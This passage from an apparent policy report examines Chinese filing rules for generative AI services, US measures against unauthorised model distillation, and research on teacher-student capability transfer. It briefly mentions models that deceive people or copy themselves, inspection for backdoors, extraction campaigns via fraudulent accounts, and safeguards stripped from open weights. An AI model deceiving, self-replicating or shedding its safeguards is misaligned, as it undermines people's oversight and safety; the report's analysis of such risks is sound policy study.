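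Two documents describe the tests, and their main pass marks are the same. TC260, China's standards committee for cybersecurity, published the first, TC260-003, as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The second is the national standard GB/T 45654, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which has applied since November 2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, but its drafters intended it to support filing and registration.

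| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
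| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The provider draws the questions used to test the service's answers from a bank of at least 2,000, which it should update every month. It also has to examine each source of training data before and after collection, and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". In the 2025 standard, the 90% pass mark for answers is in the main text, and the table's other pass marks are in an appendix of reference methods.

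An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed risks, which include content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, infringement of other people's rights, and serious errors in fields such as medicine. The questions in the last row of the table cover China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer cannot pass by training a model to refuse every question on these sensitive subjects.

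These tests cover the content of a model's answers and mostly don't measure its dangerous capabilities, which are the main focus of the EU's and California's rules. In TC260-003, the committee told providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help create biological weapons, but it set no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the passage. A small student model that had inherited its teacher's ability to carry out cyberattacks could pass every test in the table.

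### The lighter track

Some services need only registration, 登记 (*dengji*), rather than a full filing. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the latest of its regular notices, limits registration to applications that directly call a filed model's capabilities through a programming interface (API) or "other means". Guangzhou asks for most of the documents needed for a full filing, but not the safety assessment report. A registered service receives an "online number" instead of a filing number. Filed and registered services must both display the name and number of the model they use.

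Official sources differ on who decides registrations. The national CAC's notice assigns them to its local offices, whereas official guidance from Guangzhou describes one procedure for both filing and registration, ending with the national CAC. The national notice is probably the better guide.

It is also unclear how much testing a registered service needs. In December 2026 the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau described filing as an entry procedure, not proof of safety. According to Yicai's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护* (2026), the bureau added that a company that calls a filed model is a service provider and has to complete its own registration and safety assessment. This is compatible with Guangzhou's guide if the company has to assess its service but need not submit a report. A company that read only the guide could easily conclude that no assessment was necessary.

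Registration is growing faster than filing. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the year-end figures for 2025 and the additions during the year. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives the August figures.

| Date | Filed services | Registered services |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
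| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In 2025 the authorities added 446 filed services and 330 registered ones. In the first ten months of 2026 they added 497 filed and 520 registered services, including 133 and 224 in September and October. Some of this growth may reflect enforcement rather than new products. In *企业AI备案了吗？*, Zhu and Lü (朱 and 吕, 2026), two lawyers at the firm Jincheng Tongda, report that a national campaign begun in April prioritized action against unfiled and unregistered services. Its first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, though for all kinds of violations. They also describe a company that thought its supplier's filing covered its own app until local officials told it otherwise.

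### Does the base have to be on file?

Under TC260-003, a provider offering a service based on a third party's foundation model "shall use a foundation model that has been filed". Read strictly, this rules out any public-facing service built on an unfiled model, even if anyone can download the model's weights.

The 2025 standard has no such clause. It also drops the definition of a foundation model and only recommends that providers disclose which one they use. The drafters may have thought the clause unnecessary because registration already requires a filed base model. They may also have wanted to let companies file services built on other models. The standard does not formally withdraw TC260-003, so a provincial office could still apply the older clause.

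Even under TC260-003, failing one requirement did not automatically end an application. A provider could report that it did not conform, explain why, and show that other measures achieved the same level of safety. The assessment would then conclude that the service partly met the requirements, and the authorities would decide whether that was enough.

### Where the line falls

Neither standard mentions distillation or quantisation, and the CAC's notice does not define "other means" of calling a model. The table therefore relies heavily on inference and on Zhu and Lü's reading.

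| How the service uses another model | Likely procedure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a filed model through its API | Registration | CAC notice |
| The same, with its own prompts or a database to consult | Registration | Lawyers' reading |
| Runs a filed model's open weights unchanged | Probably registration | Inference from "other means" |
| Runs an unfiled model's open weights | Full filing | Lawyers' reading |
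| Fine-tunes a filed model | Full filing if the change is substantial | Lawyers' reading; no official threshold |
| Distils a filed model into a new one | Full filing | Inference |
| Calls an unfiled foreign model | Not eligible for registration | CAC notice |

Running a filed model's open weights on one's own servers is a kind of direct use, so registration seems appropriate. But CAC filings cover services, and the downloadable weights may differ from the version behind the filed service. They also come without the developer's moderation system. For these reasons, a local office could reasonably ask for a full filing.

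Zhu and Lü found no published threshold at which a fine-tuned model needs its own filing. They suggest considering whether the weights have changed, whether the model's capabilities have changed substantially, whether the company controls the model independently, and who is responsible for its output. Almost all fine-tuning changes the weights, so under the first factor alone, nearly every fine-tuned model would need a full filing. Two provincial offices could judge the second factor differently. The EU's one-third rule is a poor measure of risk, but a company can at least calculate whether a model crosses the threshold.

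A distilled model is easier to classify. Student's developer trained new weights, and a service running those weights does not call Teacher, so it should not be able to rely on Teacher's filing even if Student's answers are almost identical. The result is much the same in the EU.

Distillation may cause more difficulty in the training-data review. Under the 2025 standard, a company that buys training data needs a contract, commitments about the data's source, quality and safety, and supporting evidence. These requirements would apply if Student's developer bought a trillion tokens of text directly from Teacher's developer. Text generated through an ordinary API account might instead count as data the company had produced itself, which requires only collection records.

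The standard also forbids collecting data that others have "expressly declared" off limits. Its examples are websites that block automated collection and people who refuse to share personal information. A clause in Teacher's terms of use that prohibits training other models on Teacher's answers might also count. Article 7 of the Interim Measures similarly requires both training data and foundation models to come from lawful sources. Chinese law may therefore restrict some of the distillation that American companies accuse Chinese developers of (covered in the next chapter), but the CAC does not appear to have applied the rules this way.

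Developers often compress models to run on phones, and the authorities evidently consider where a service runs as well as which model it uses. The Beijing cyberspace office's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (July 2026) announced filings for seven services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence. In November, Yicai reported that Apple had also completed filing for tablets and laptops. Quantised Copy is too large for a phone, but a 4-bit version of Student would take up only about 5 gigabytes. Under the 2025 standard, its provider would need to check answers on the device, keep safety logs and send out security updates. If a company only replaced Teacher with Quantised Copy in an existing online service, it would be updating that service. Whether the update requires a new assessment depends on how important it is.

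### Modified Open Model with a Chinese base

Suppose a Chinese company fine-tunes a base model that the base model's developer has already filed, and offers the result, Modified Open Model, to the public as a chatbot run on its own servers. The company has changed the weights, controls the model, and is responsible for the answers. Only the effect of the fine-tuning on the model's capabilities is open to argument. The company might persuade its provincial office that the change is minor, but it should plan for a full filing. In the EU, the same company would have no duties as a model provider.

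Generating the answers for a filing would take very little compute. The table's four tests of the model's output need 2,600 answers. If each answer is 500 tokens long, a 70-billion-parameter model can produce them all with about 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP, or six minutes on one H100 chip. Writing the question bank and having people judge the answers would cost far more than generating them.

The training data is a bigger problem. The company can sample its own 4 billion tokens, but not the 15 trillion used to train the base, unless the base's developer shares them. Neither the main standard nor its companion, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), explains what a company should do then. The companion does treat pre-training and fine-tuning data in separate chapters, so the company could argue that each developer should answer for the data it used. The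 main standard also calls for several sources of training data in each language, and all of this company's fine-tuning data came from Teacher. The company could point to the variety of the base's training data, though it cannot document that variety, or add some text from other sources.

The company could avoid these problems by not changing the model's weights. If it called the filed base model through an API and kept its specialist material in a database, it would probably only need to register the service. The service might be worse at specialised tasks, but the company could launch it without submitting a safety assessment report.

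### The same model with a foreign base

If a foreign developer published the base model and nobody has filed it in China, a company building on it cannot use registration. On a strict reading of TC260-003, the company cannot offer the service at all. On a more generous reading, it can file the downloaded model itself, and the service would then run on a filed model. Zhu and Lü in effect support the second reading, because they discuss unfiled open models as candidates for a full filing and do not suggest that companies are barred from using them. The missing clause in the 2025 standard also supports it.

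The company would then have to make a model trained abroad pass Chinese content tests. The foreign developer probably did not train it to refuse the questions that Chinese officials expect a model to refuse, and Teacher's text would not help if Teacher is foreign too. The company might need a second round of fine-tuning just for the filing. It would also have to show that it used a "reasonable" combination of foreign and domestic training data, though the standard gives no ratio. Finally, it would have to inspect the model for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). This requirement, new in the 2025 standard, also applies to Chinese models, but it is harder to meet when a developer the company does not know trained the weights.

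For most companies, switching to a filed Chinese base model would be easier. The legal difference between the two bases need not reflect a difference in safety. Even if they performed identically on every test, a company building on the Chinese one would have an advantage because someone had already run a public service on that base and filed it.

Calling a closed foreign model is riskier still. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a major app store announced the removal of almost 100 apps connected with ChatGPT because they lacked the permits required in China. Xie and Zhao quote the store's explanation, which relied on earlier rules for synthetic content. Foreign companies entering the Chinese market face the same choice. Sabio, in *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*, from a firm that helps companies enter that market, recommends building on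 a filed model so that registration is likely to be enough.

### Changes after filing

The two tracks put much of the responsibility on the developers of base models. A filed model goes through provincial and national review once, and hundreds of applications can then rely on the result. This saves officials from testing the same model repeatedly and gives them someone to contact if a fault appears in many applications at once. But a weakness that the reviewers miss spreads to every application built on the model. The notice and the two standards do not cover what happens to registered services if the CAC cancels their base model's filing.

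It is hard to tell how concentrated the system has become. Filed services still outnumber registered ones, so the totals alone do not show that a few base models dominate. But many filed services may be fine-tuned versions of the same popular open models, which would make concentration higher than the registration figures imply.

A filing also describes a model at one moment, while developers keep changing their models. Under the 2025 standard, a provider must repeat its safety assessment after an "important" update, but the standard does not define "important" and lets the provider do the assessment in-house. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 recorded a changed filing for only one of the more than 1,100 services on file. Developers surely updated more than one model in those two months, so most updates evidently do not change the public record.

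A model can also get worse and still meet the pass marks. If fine-tuning reduces the share of questions a base model correctly refuses from 99% to 95%, the model fails five times as often but still passes. The same can happen to an application that calls the base model through an API, because the base model's developer can change the model without the application's owner doing anything.

Registration makes a service's base model unusually easy to identify, because users can see its name and filing number. The information is less complete for the services that changed their base most. A company that files a fine-tuned model receives its own number, and the 2025 standard only recommends that it name the foundation model. Some institutions ask for more. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), an internal form for the university's AI projects, has a line for the name of any base model that a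 team has fine-tuned, Chinese or foreign, and its filing number if it has one. A similar line in the public register would let users and regulators find every filed service built on a faulty base, although it would not identify the teacher of a distilled model.

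## US measures against distillation without the developer's consent

Chinese regulators want to know which base model a service runs on. American officials have become more concerned with consent, particularly when Chinese developers train models on the answers of American ones without permission. The US measures and proposals do not depend on a student model's compute or abilities. Under a bill now in Congress, a foreign company could face sanctions for training a harmless student in breach of the teacher's terms, but not for training a dangerous one with permission.

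### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accuses three Chinese developers of training their models on the output of its model Claude. By Anthropic's count, they had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, and that it caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. OpenAI made similar accusations early in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

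Anthropic did not say how much text these exchanges produced. If they averaged 2,000 tokens each, the total would be 32 billion tokens, of which DeepSeek's share would be 300 million. The total would be eight times what Teacher generated for Modified Open Model, but only 3% of what it generated for Student. It would make up about 0.2% of the data in a training run of 15 trillion tokens, far below the 10% at which the 2025 export rule started to count a teacher's compute. Some of the use would have fallen outside New York's old definition of distillation, because Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning.

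In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI widened the accusation in a joint advisory on distillation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

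The advisory names the American models each company allegedly used, but some of the details are inconsistent. It lists twelve models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but then the dates given for the distillation are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a licence permitting almost any use.

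The main reply came from China's Commerce Ministry rather than the six companies. The ministry called the claims groundless, said distillation was common practice among American companies too, and threatened countermeasures, according to KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*, an Associated Press story. In July, the ministry had answered an earlier accusation against Moonshot. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, points out that the ministry denied the distillation while also arguing that everyone does it.

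*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. Reuters found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to train rivals. These findings make a blanket denial hard to believe, but they do not confirm the agencies' account of each company.

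### What existing law can do

A developer's simplest claim is for breach of contract. The large American developers forbid customers to use a model's output to build competing models, and can close the account of anyone who does. They can also sue, but they would have to prove their losses and then collect damages, possibly in China. Federal copyright law may also override the claim. In 2024, a federal court in California ruled that it overrode X's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that had collected public posts from the site in breach of its terms. More importantly for derived models, a contract binds only the parties to it, so Teacher's terms do not bind someone who merely downloads Student's published weights.

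The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to obtain information do not exceed their access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who trains a model on Teacher's answers therefore probably does not break this law. Prosecutors would have a better case against a company that lied about its identity or returned after the developer had banned it. Even then, the Act would punish the access and would not make the resulting model unlawful.

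Trade secret law applies readily to stolen weights. If a thief took Teacher's weights and rounded them to make Quantised Copy, the copy would still contain the secret. The law is harder to apply to a model's answers, because the developer sells them to anyone who pays and the Defend Trade Secrets Act expressly permits reverse engineering. A developer could rely on *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which a federal appeals court held that using software to collect millions of insurance quotes might be improper, even though anyone could request a single quote. The developer's claim would be stronger for text that customers do not see in full, such as reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before it answers, which developers often hide or summarise. Anthropic says Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

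Trade secret law is also the existing tool most likely to apply to a model after its maker passes it on to others. It covers people who use a secret when they know, or have reason to know, that someone else obtained it improperly, and a court can order them to stop. If an American company fine-tunes one of the models named in the September advisory, the developer of the American teacher model could argue that the company had reason to know where the model's abilities came from. The developer would still have to identify a particular secret and show that the model contains it, which is much harder for a general skill in programming than for a stolen file.

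The US International Trade Commission can block imports of goods made with stolen trade secrets. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled that this power covers physical articles and not digital files sent into the country, so it would not cover a downloaded model.

Copyright is the weakest tool. US copyright law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so most of the text that Teacher writes by itself is unprotected. If the text is unprotected, a student trained on it is not a "derivative work" in the copyright sense. Developers also commonly assign any rights they have in the output to the customer. A developer that still held a valid copyright would face the same fair-use defence that AI companies use when authors sue them.

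The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) reasonably concludes that computer fraud and trade secret law are probably not enough against large, state-affiliated campaigns. These laws also work best when a developer can name a defendant and bring it to court, and few Chinese developers have substantial assets in the United States that a court could seize.

### H.R. 8283 and its Senate counterpart

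Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283 on 15 April 2026. Under this bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the forbidden act is a "model extraction attack". The April text defines this as "the unauthorized extracting of a closed-source AI model's capabilities" in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. At least one of three further conditions must hold:

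- the querying gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- it relies on fraudulent or unauthorised credentials
- it breaks terms that specifically prohibit using the output to build or improve another model.

Officials may infer the purpose from circumstances such as the number of queries, their focus on particular abilities, or how closely their timing matches the development of another model. Training that complies with the owner's terms is not an attack, so the owner's terms of service determine much of what the government may punish. If two companies sell equally capable models and only one bans training on the answers, the same conduct is an attack only when it targets that company's model.

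There is no minimum quantity of output, compute threshold or capability test, and the new model need not work or even exist. But the definition is narrower than the title suggests. It refers to "querying", so stealing Teacher's weights outright does not clearly count. It also covers only closed models with American owners, which excludes Moonshot's alleged use of GPT-oss-20b.

Sanctions apply to "entities of concern", which in the April text include any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, not just Chinese or Russian organisations. If Teacher's terms prohibit all training on its answers, a French university that used a few thousand of them to train a spam filter would count as one. An American company would not be covered even if it copied Teacher on a much larger scale, because it is not foreign.

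Once the bill became law, the State Department would have 180 days to identify who had conducted attacks, and would publish a list of those active in the past year. Within 210 days of enactment, an interagency committee would vote on adding companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. The vote would cover only attacks that happen after the State Department completes its first assessment, which excludes the campaigns alleged so far. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the committee would have only 30 days of new conduct to consider before its deadline.

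Past attacks could still lead to a harsher penalty. The bill allows, but does not require, the president to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to freeze the assets of any company the assessment identified and prohibit transactions in its property. Anyone who deliberately broke such an order could face up to 20 years in prison.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill on 22 April, so parts of this wording may have changed. The committee approved the amended bill 43–0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a legislative tracker. The full House appears not to have voted on it by early December. Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November.

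The Senate counterpart is S. 5252, the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act. Senator Bill Hagerty introduced it on 5 August with one other Republican and two Democrats. It went to the Banking Committee and appears to have gone no further. Its official purpose is almost identical to the House bill's, and its record cites the same statutes on emergency sanctions and export control. The Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) likewise describes the bill's targets as foreign actors who take American companies' proprietary capabilities.

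Two related bills focus on defence rather than punishment. One would let AI companies share information about distillation and other threats (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The other would have the federal standards agency, NIST, develop guidance for countering distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

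### What the executive has done

The White House has mostly issued accusations and warnings. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed a memorandum accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate campaigns to distil American models, WYSU (2026) reports. The next day the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the think tank IAPS supported the memorandum but wanted specific ways to hold the companies accountable and a link to chip controls.

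In July a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). The security agencies repeated the accusation in September. Their advisory, which imposes no duties or penalties, recommends that American companies detect suspicious use, share what they learn, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

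The Commerce Department could add the accused companies to the Entity List without waiting for Congress. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes the steps the government took in April, and Just Security also published a proposal to escalate gradually, from the Entity List to a sanctions order under emergency powers. But the government had listed no company over distillation by mid-October (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*) and appears to have listed none since. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, was already on the list because the Commerce Department added it in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military.

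### Do the consequences follow the model?

None of the federal measures expressly imposes any consequence on the model that distillation produces, or on anything made from that model. The April text of H.R. 8283 provides for sanctions against companies and, in some cases, their affiliates, but it does not order anyone to delete or withdraw a student model, or to label it as a product of extraction.

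The bill also treats Student and Modified Open Model the same, unlike almost every other rule. The table assumes that Teacher has an American owner whose terms prohibit training on Teacher's answers without permission.

| Model and maker | Extraction attack? | Consequence under H.R. 8283 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised Copy, made by Teacher's developer | No | None |
| Quantised Copy, made from stolen weights | Not clearly, since nobody queried Teacher | None, though trade secret law applies |
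| Student, made with permission | No | None |
| Student, made in China without permission | Yes | Possible sanctions on the company |
| Student, made by an American company without permission | Yes, on the definition alone | None, because the company is not foreign |
| Modified Open Model, fine-tuned in China without permission | Yes, even with 4 billion tokens | Possible sanctions on the company |
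| An American fine-tune of a published Student | No | None |

The situation in the last row may already be common. The September advisory alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K2, an open-weight model, on data from GPT-4o. An American company can fine-tune Kimi K2 without querying GPT-4o, and so without attacking it. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would not stop American companies from downloading the published weights, because the list restricts what people send to a listed company, and a download sends Moonshot nothing.

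Freezing a company's assets could indirectly limit the use of its models. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) note that some new Chinese model licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. An American business could not sign or pay for such an agreement with a company whose property the president had blocked. The business might then have to stop selling a product built on that company's model, however much it had changed the weights.

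The law is less clear for a model that people can use without further payment or agreement. The government could argue that the blocked company still has a property interest in the weights through its licence. A user could answer that the emergency powers law does not let the president restrict "information or informational materials", and that published weights are information. The bill does not resolve this question, so a court would probably have to decide it.

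### Purchasing bans and American versions of Chinese models

Governments can also refuse to buy or use a model. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the Defense Department to keep AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer, out of the department's systems. The ban also covers successors to that AI.

Whether the ban covers a derivative model can depend on the word "developed". In January 2025 DeepSeek published a version of Meta's Llama that it had fine-tuned on answers from its R1 model. A month later Perplexity, an American company, published R1 1776, a version of R1 further trained to remove Chinese censorship. The ban should cover the Llama version because DeepSeek developed it in the ordinary sense, even though Meta did nearly all the pre-training. A supplier could argue that the ban does not apply to R1 1776 because Perplexity developed it, although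 almost everything in the weights came from DeepSeek.

The word "successor" probably doesn't close this gap, because it most naturally means the next version from the same developer, not a model that another company made from an old one. A contracting officer could reasonably disagree, since any reason to distrust R1's training also applies to a lightly modified R1. The case for coverage is stronger for a quantised copy of R1, because rounding the weights hardly amounts to developing a new model, and weaker for an American student model trained from random weights on R1's answers.

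State bans are often narrower. In early 2025, Texas and New York barred DeepSeek's app from government devices. A state employee who uses an American service built on DeepSeek's weights, or an American fine-tune of those weights, has not installed the app.

A legislature could extend such bans to any model that contains, or started from, a listed developer's weights. That wording would cover R1 1776 but not models that only learned from R1's output. Extending the bans to distilled models would be much riskier for suppliers, because ordinary web text now includes the output of Chinese models. An American developer could fall under a ban without knowingly using those models.

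Even the narrower wording would be difficult to enforce. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that companies can adapt a model, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin, and that replacing it can then take months. Its investigators sought records from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of Cursor, to learn how American companies use Chinese models. An agency could instead require every supplier to declare its base model, much as China makes registered services display theirs. A later chapter covers how the agency might check these declarations. The defence bill for fiscal 2027 would be an obvious place for such a rule. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill by mid-October.

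### Lost advantage, missing safeguards and fair use

Supporters of these measures argue that distillation lets Chinese companies benefit from American research without paying for it. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs H.R. 8283, also sees distillation as a way around export controls on chips, because a company that can copy a model's abilities needs less computing power to develop its own model. Anthropic adds that China's rapid progress makes the chip controls look ineffective, but that much of this progress depends on American models.

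Their other main argument is about safety. Anthropic says that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the originals, and that publishing the weights spreads the danger further. This is plausible because refusals are easily lost in distillation, but Anthropic's statement includes no test results. The argument also applies to student models made with permission. A rule requiring every student model to pass a safety test would address missing safeguards more directly than a rule based on consent. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from the latest Zhipu model for a few thousand dollars, but that is a problem with open weights in general.

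Critics, including Klaassen (2026) in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, accuse the government of a double standard. On 1 September the Justice Department told a court that training AI on copyrighted text is fair use. A week later the security agencies condemned Chinese companies for training on American models' output.

The government can answer in part that fair use is a defence to a copyright claim and does not excuse fraud or breach of contract. It is consistent to let people learn from material while prohibiting them from using a false identity to get access to it. This answer works for the first two conditions in H.R. 8283, which concern access controls and false credentials. It works poorly for the third, which requires only a breach of the terms. Many publishers' terms also prohibit AI training, and Congress is not proposing to sanction American companies that ignored them.

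Illicit distillation is also hard to separate from ordinary work. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and says that leading laboratories routinely use it on their own models. Fortune (2026) asked in February where the wrongdoing ends and standard industry practice begins. H.R. 8283 uses consent to distinguish the two. That test is workable for a single teacher model and student model, but few companies could trace consent through a chain of models and datasets. The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill's aims but wants a narrower definition, stronger rules on evidence and protection for legitimate research.

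There is little evidence of how much distillation has helped. The agencies infer from its scale and sophistication that it is central to the Chinese companies' work, but neither they nor Anthropic compare a model trained on American output with the same model trained without it. Computing power still matters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas. Anthropic says that distilling on this scale requires advanced chips. Distillation and computing power probably reinforce each other, so it is hard to say how far behind a company such as Moonshot would be if it had never used Claude.

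## Does a student inherit its teacher's capabilities? Evidence and proposed counting rules

Outsiders cannot rerun Moonshot's training without Claude, but researchers can train the same small model with and without a teacher and compare the results. These experiments matter for the law because a compute total is useful only if it tracks ability. Leaving out the teacher's compute makes the total far too low if students take on most of their teachers' ability, while including it makes the total far too high if they take on little.

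### Distillation compared with ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues ran the largest controlled study of distillation they knew of. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on between a few billion and 512 billion tokens of English web text. In some experiments they kept the teacher fixed and varied the student's size and training data, and in others they did the reverse. The students learned only from soft labels. The researchers measured loss, which is the average of −log q on unseen text. Lower loss is better.

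From the results they fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss to within about 1%. In simplified form it is

L_S = L_T + F × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ,

where L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's, N is the student's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. The part in brackets shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. F depends on how good the teacher is and how well the student would have learned by itself. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through L_T. Two teachers with the same loss therefore produce equally good students, even if one of them took ten times as much compute to train.

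Distillation can beat ordinary training, depending on whether the teacher's compute is counted. If a teacher already exists and its compute is ignored, distillation produces a better student for the same student compute, up to a budget that rises with the student's size. Beyond that budget, ordinary training catches up. If the total includes training a teacher for just one student, ordinary training always does better.

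In these experiments, a student is never better than an ordinary model of the same size trained with the student's and teacher's combined compute. Counting all of the teacher's compute can therefore only overstate the student's ability, while leaving it out understates that ability wherever distillation helps. The right figure is somewhere in between and varies with the student, the data and the teacher.

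Soft labels may help Student little, because distillation loses its advantage when data is plentiful. Student trains on 1,500 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in the usual recipe for minimizing loss with a given amount of compute. If so, the method that brings Student closest to being classed as a systemic-risk model in the EU may also be the one that improves it least. But this is a long extrapolation, since Student's 15 trillion tokens are 29 times the longest run in the study. Busbridge and colleagues note that distillation improved Google's Gemma models and Nvidia's Minitron models, while another team found that it made models worse. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that the formula covers only pre-training on existing text, not later training on answers written by a teacher.

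### Why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student

A better teacher has a lower L_T, which helps the student, but it also raises F, because its probabilities are harder for a weak student to imitate. As the teacher improves, L_T at first falls faster than F grows, so the student improves too. Past a certain point F grows faster, and the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues argue that the gap is in learning ability, not just size, so a student that trains for longer can make use of a better teacher.

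Several teams also found in 2026 that a larger teacher does not always help a small student. Two of them studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token. In *SOD* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters became less accurate when the researchers replaced its 4-billion-parameter teacher with a 14-billion-parameter one. They avoided the loss by adjusting the weight of the teacher's guidance at each step. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a 0.6-billion-parameter student got more useful guidance from correct solutions in its own style than from larger models, but that a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned most from an 8-billion-parameter teacher on one of the two tests. For models that handle images and text, *Switch-KD* (2026) found that a larger teacher raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's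 average score from 64.8 to 65.3 but lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter student's from 60.1 to 59.8.

These students are much smaller than Student, and some of the differences are slight. The capacity gap affects which teacher is best, but it does not mean that a small student learns nothing from a very large teacher.

A student can also surpass its teacher. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) paired small teachers with larger students, and in every such pair the student's best score was higher than the teacher's. New York's repealed clause would not have covered these students, because it required the teacher to be the larger model. A law that ranked students by their teachers' compute would sometimes put them in the wrong order.

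### The distilled DeepSeek-R1 models

Loss on web text is a poor measure of particular skills, and a teacher can pass those on with surprisingly little data. In January 2025 DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to produce about 600,000 worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming. It added about 200,000 other samples and fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on the combined set. DeepSeek's paper on R1 gives the six models' scores on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult questions from an American school mathematics competition.

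| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, for comparison | Not public | 9.3% |
| Qwen fine-tuned on R1's text | 1.5 billion | 28.9% |
| Qwen fine-tuned on R1's text | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Qwen fine-tuned on R1's text | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Llama fine-tuned on R1's text | 70 billion | 70.0% |
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8% |

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning, without using text generated by R1. That version scored 47.0%, about 26 points lower than the distilled version.

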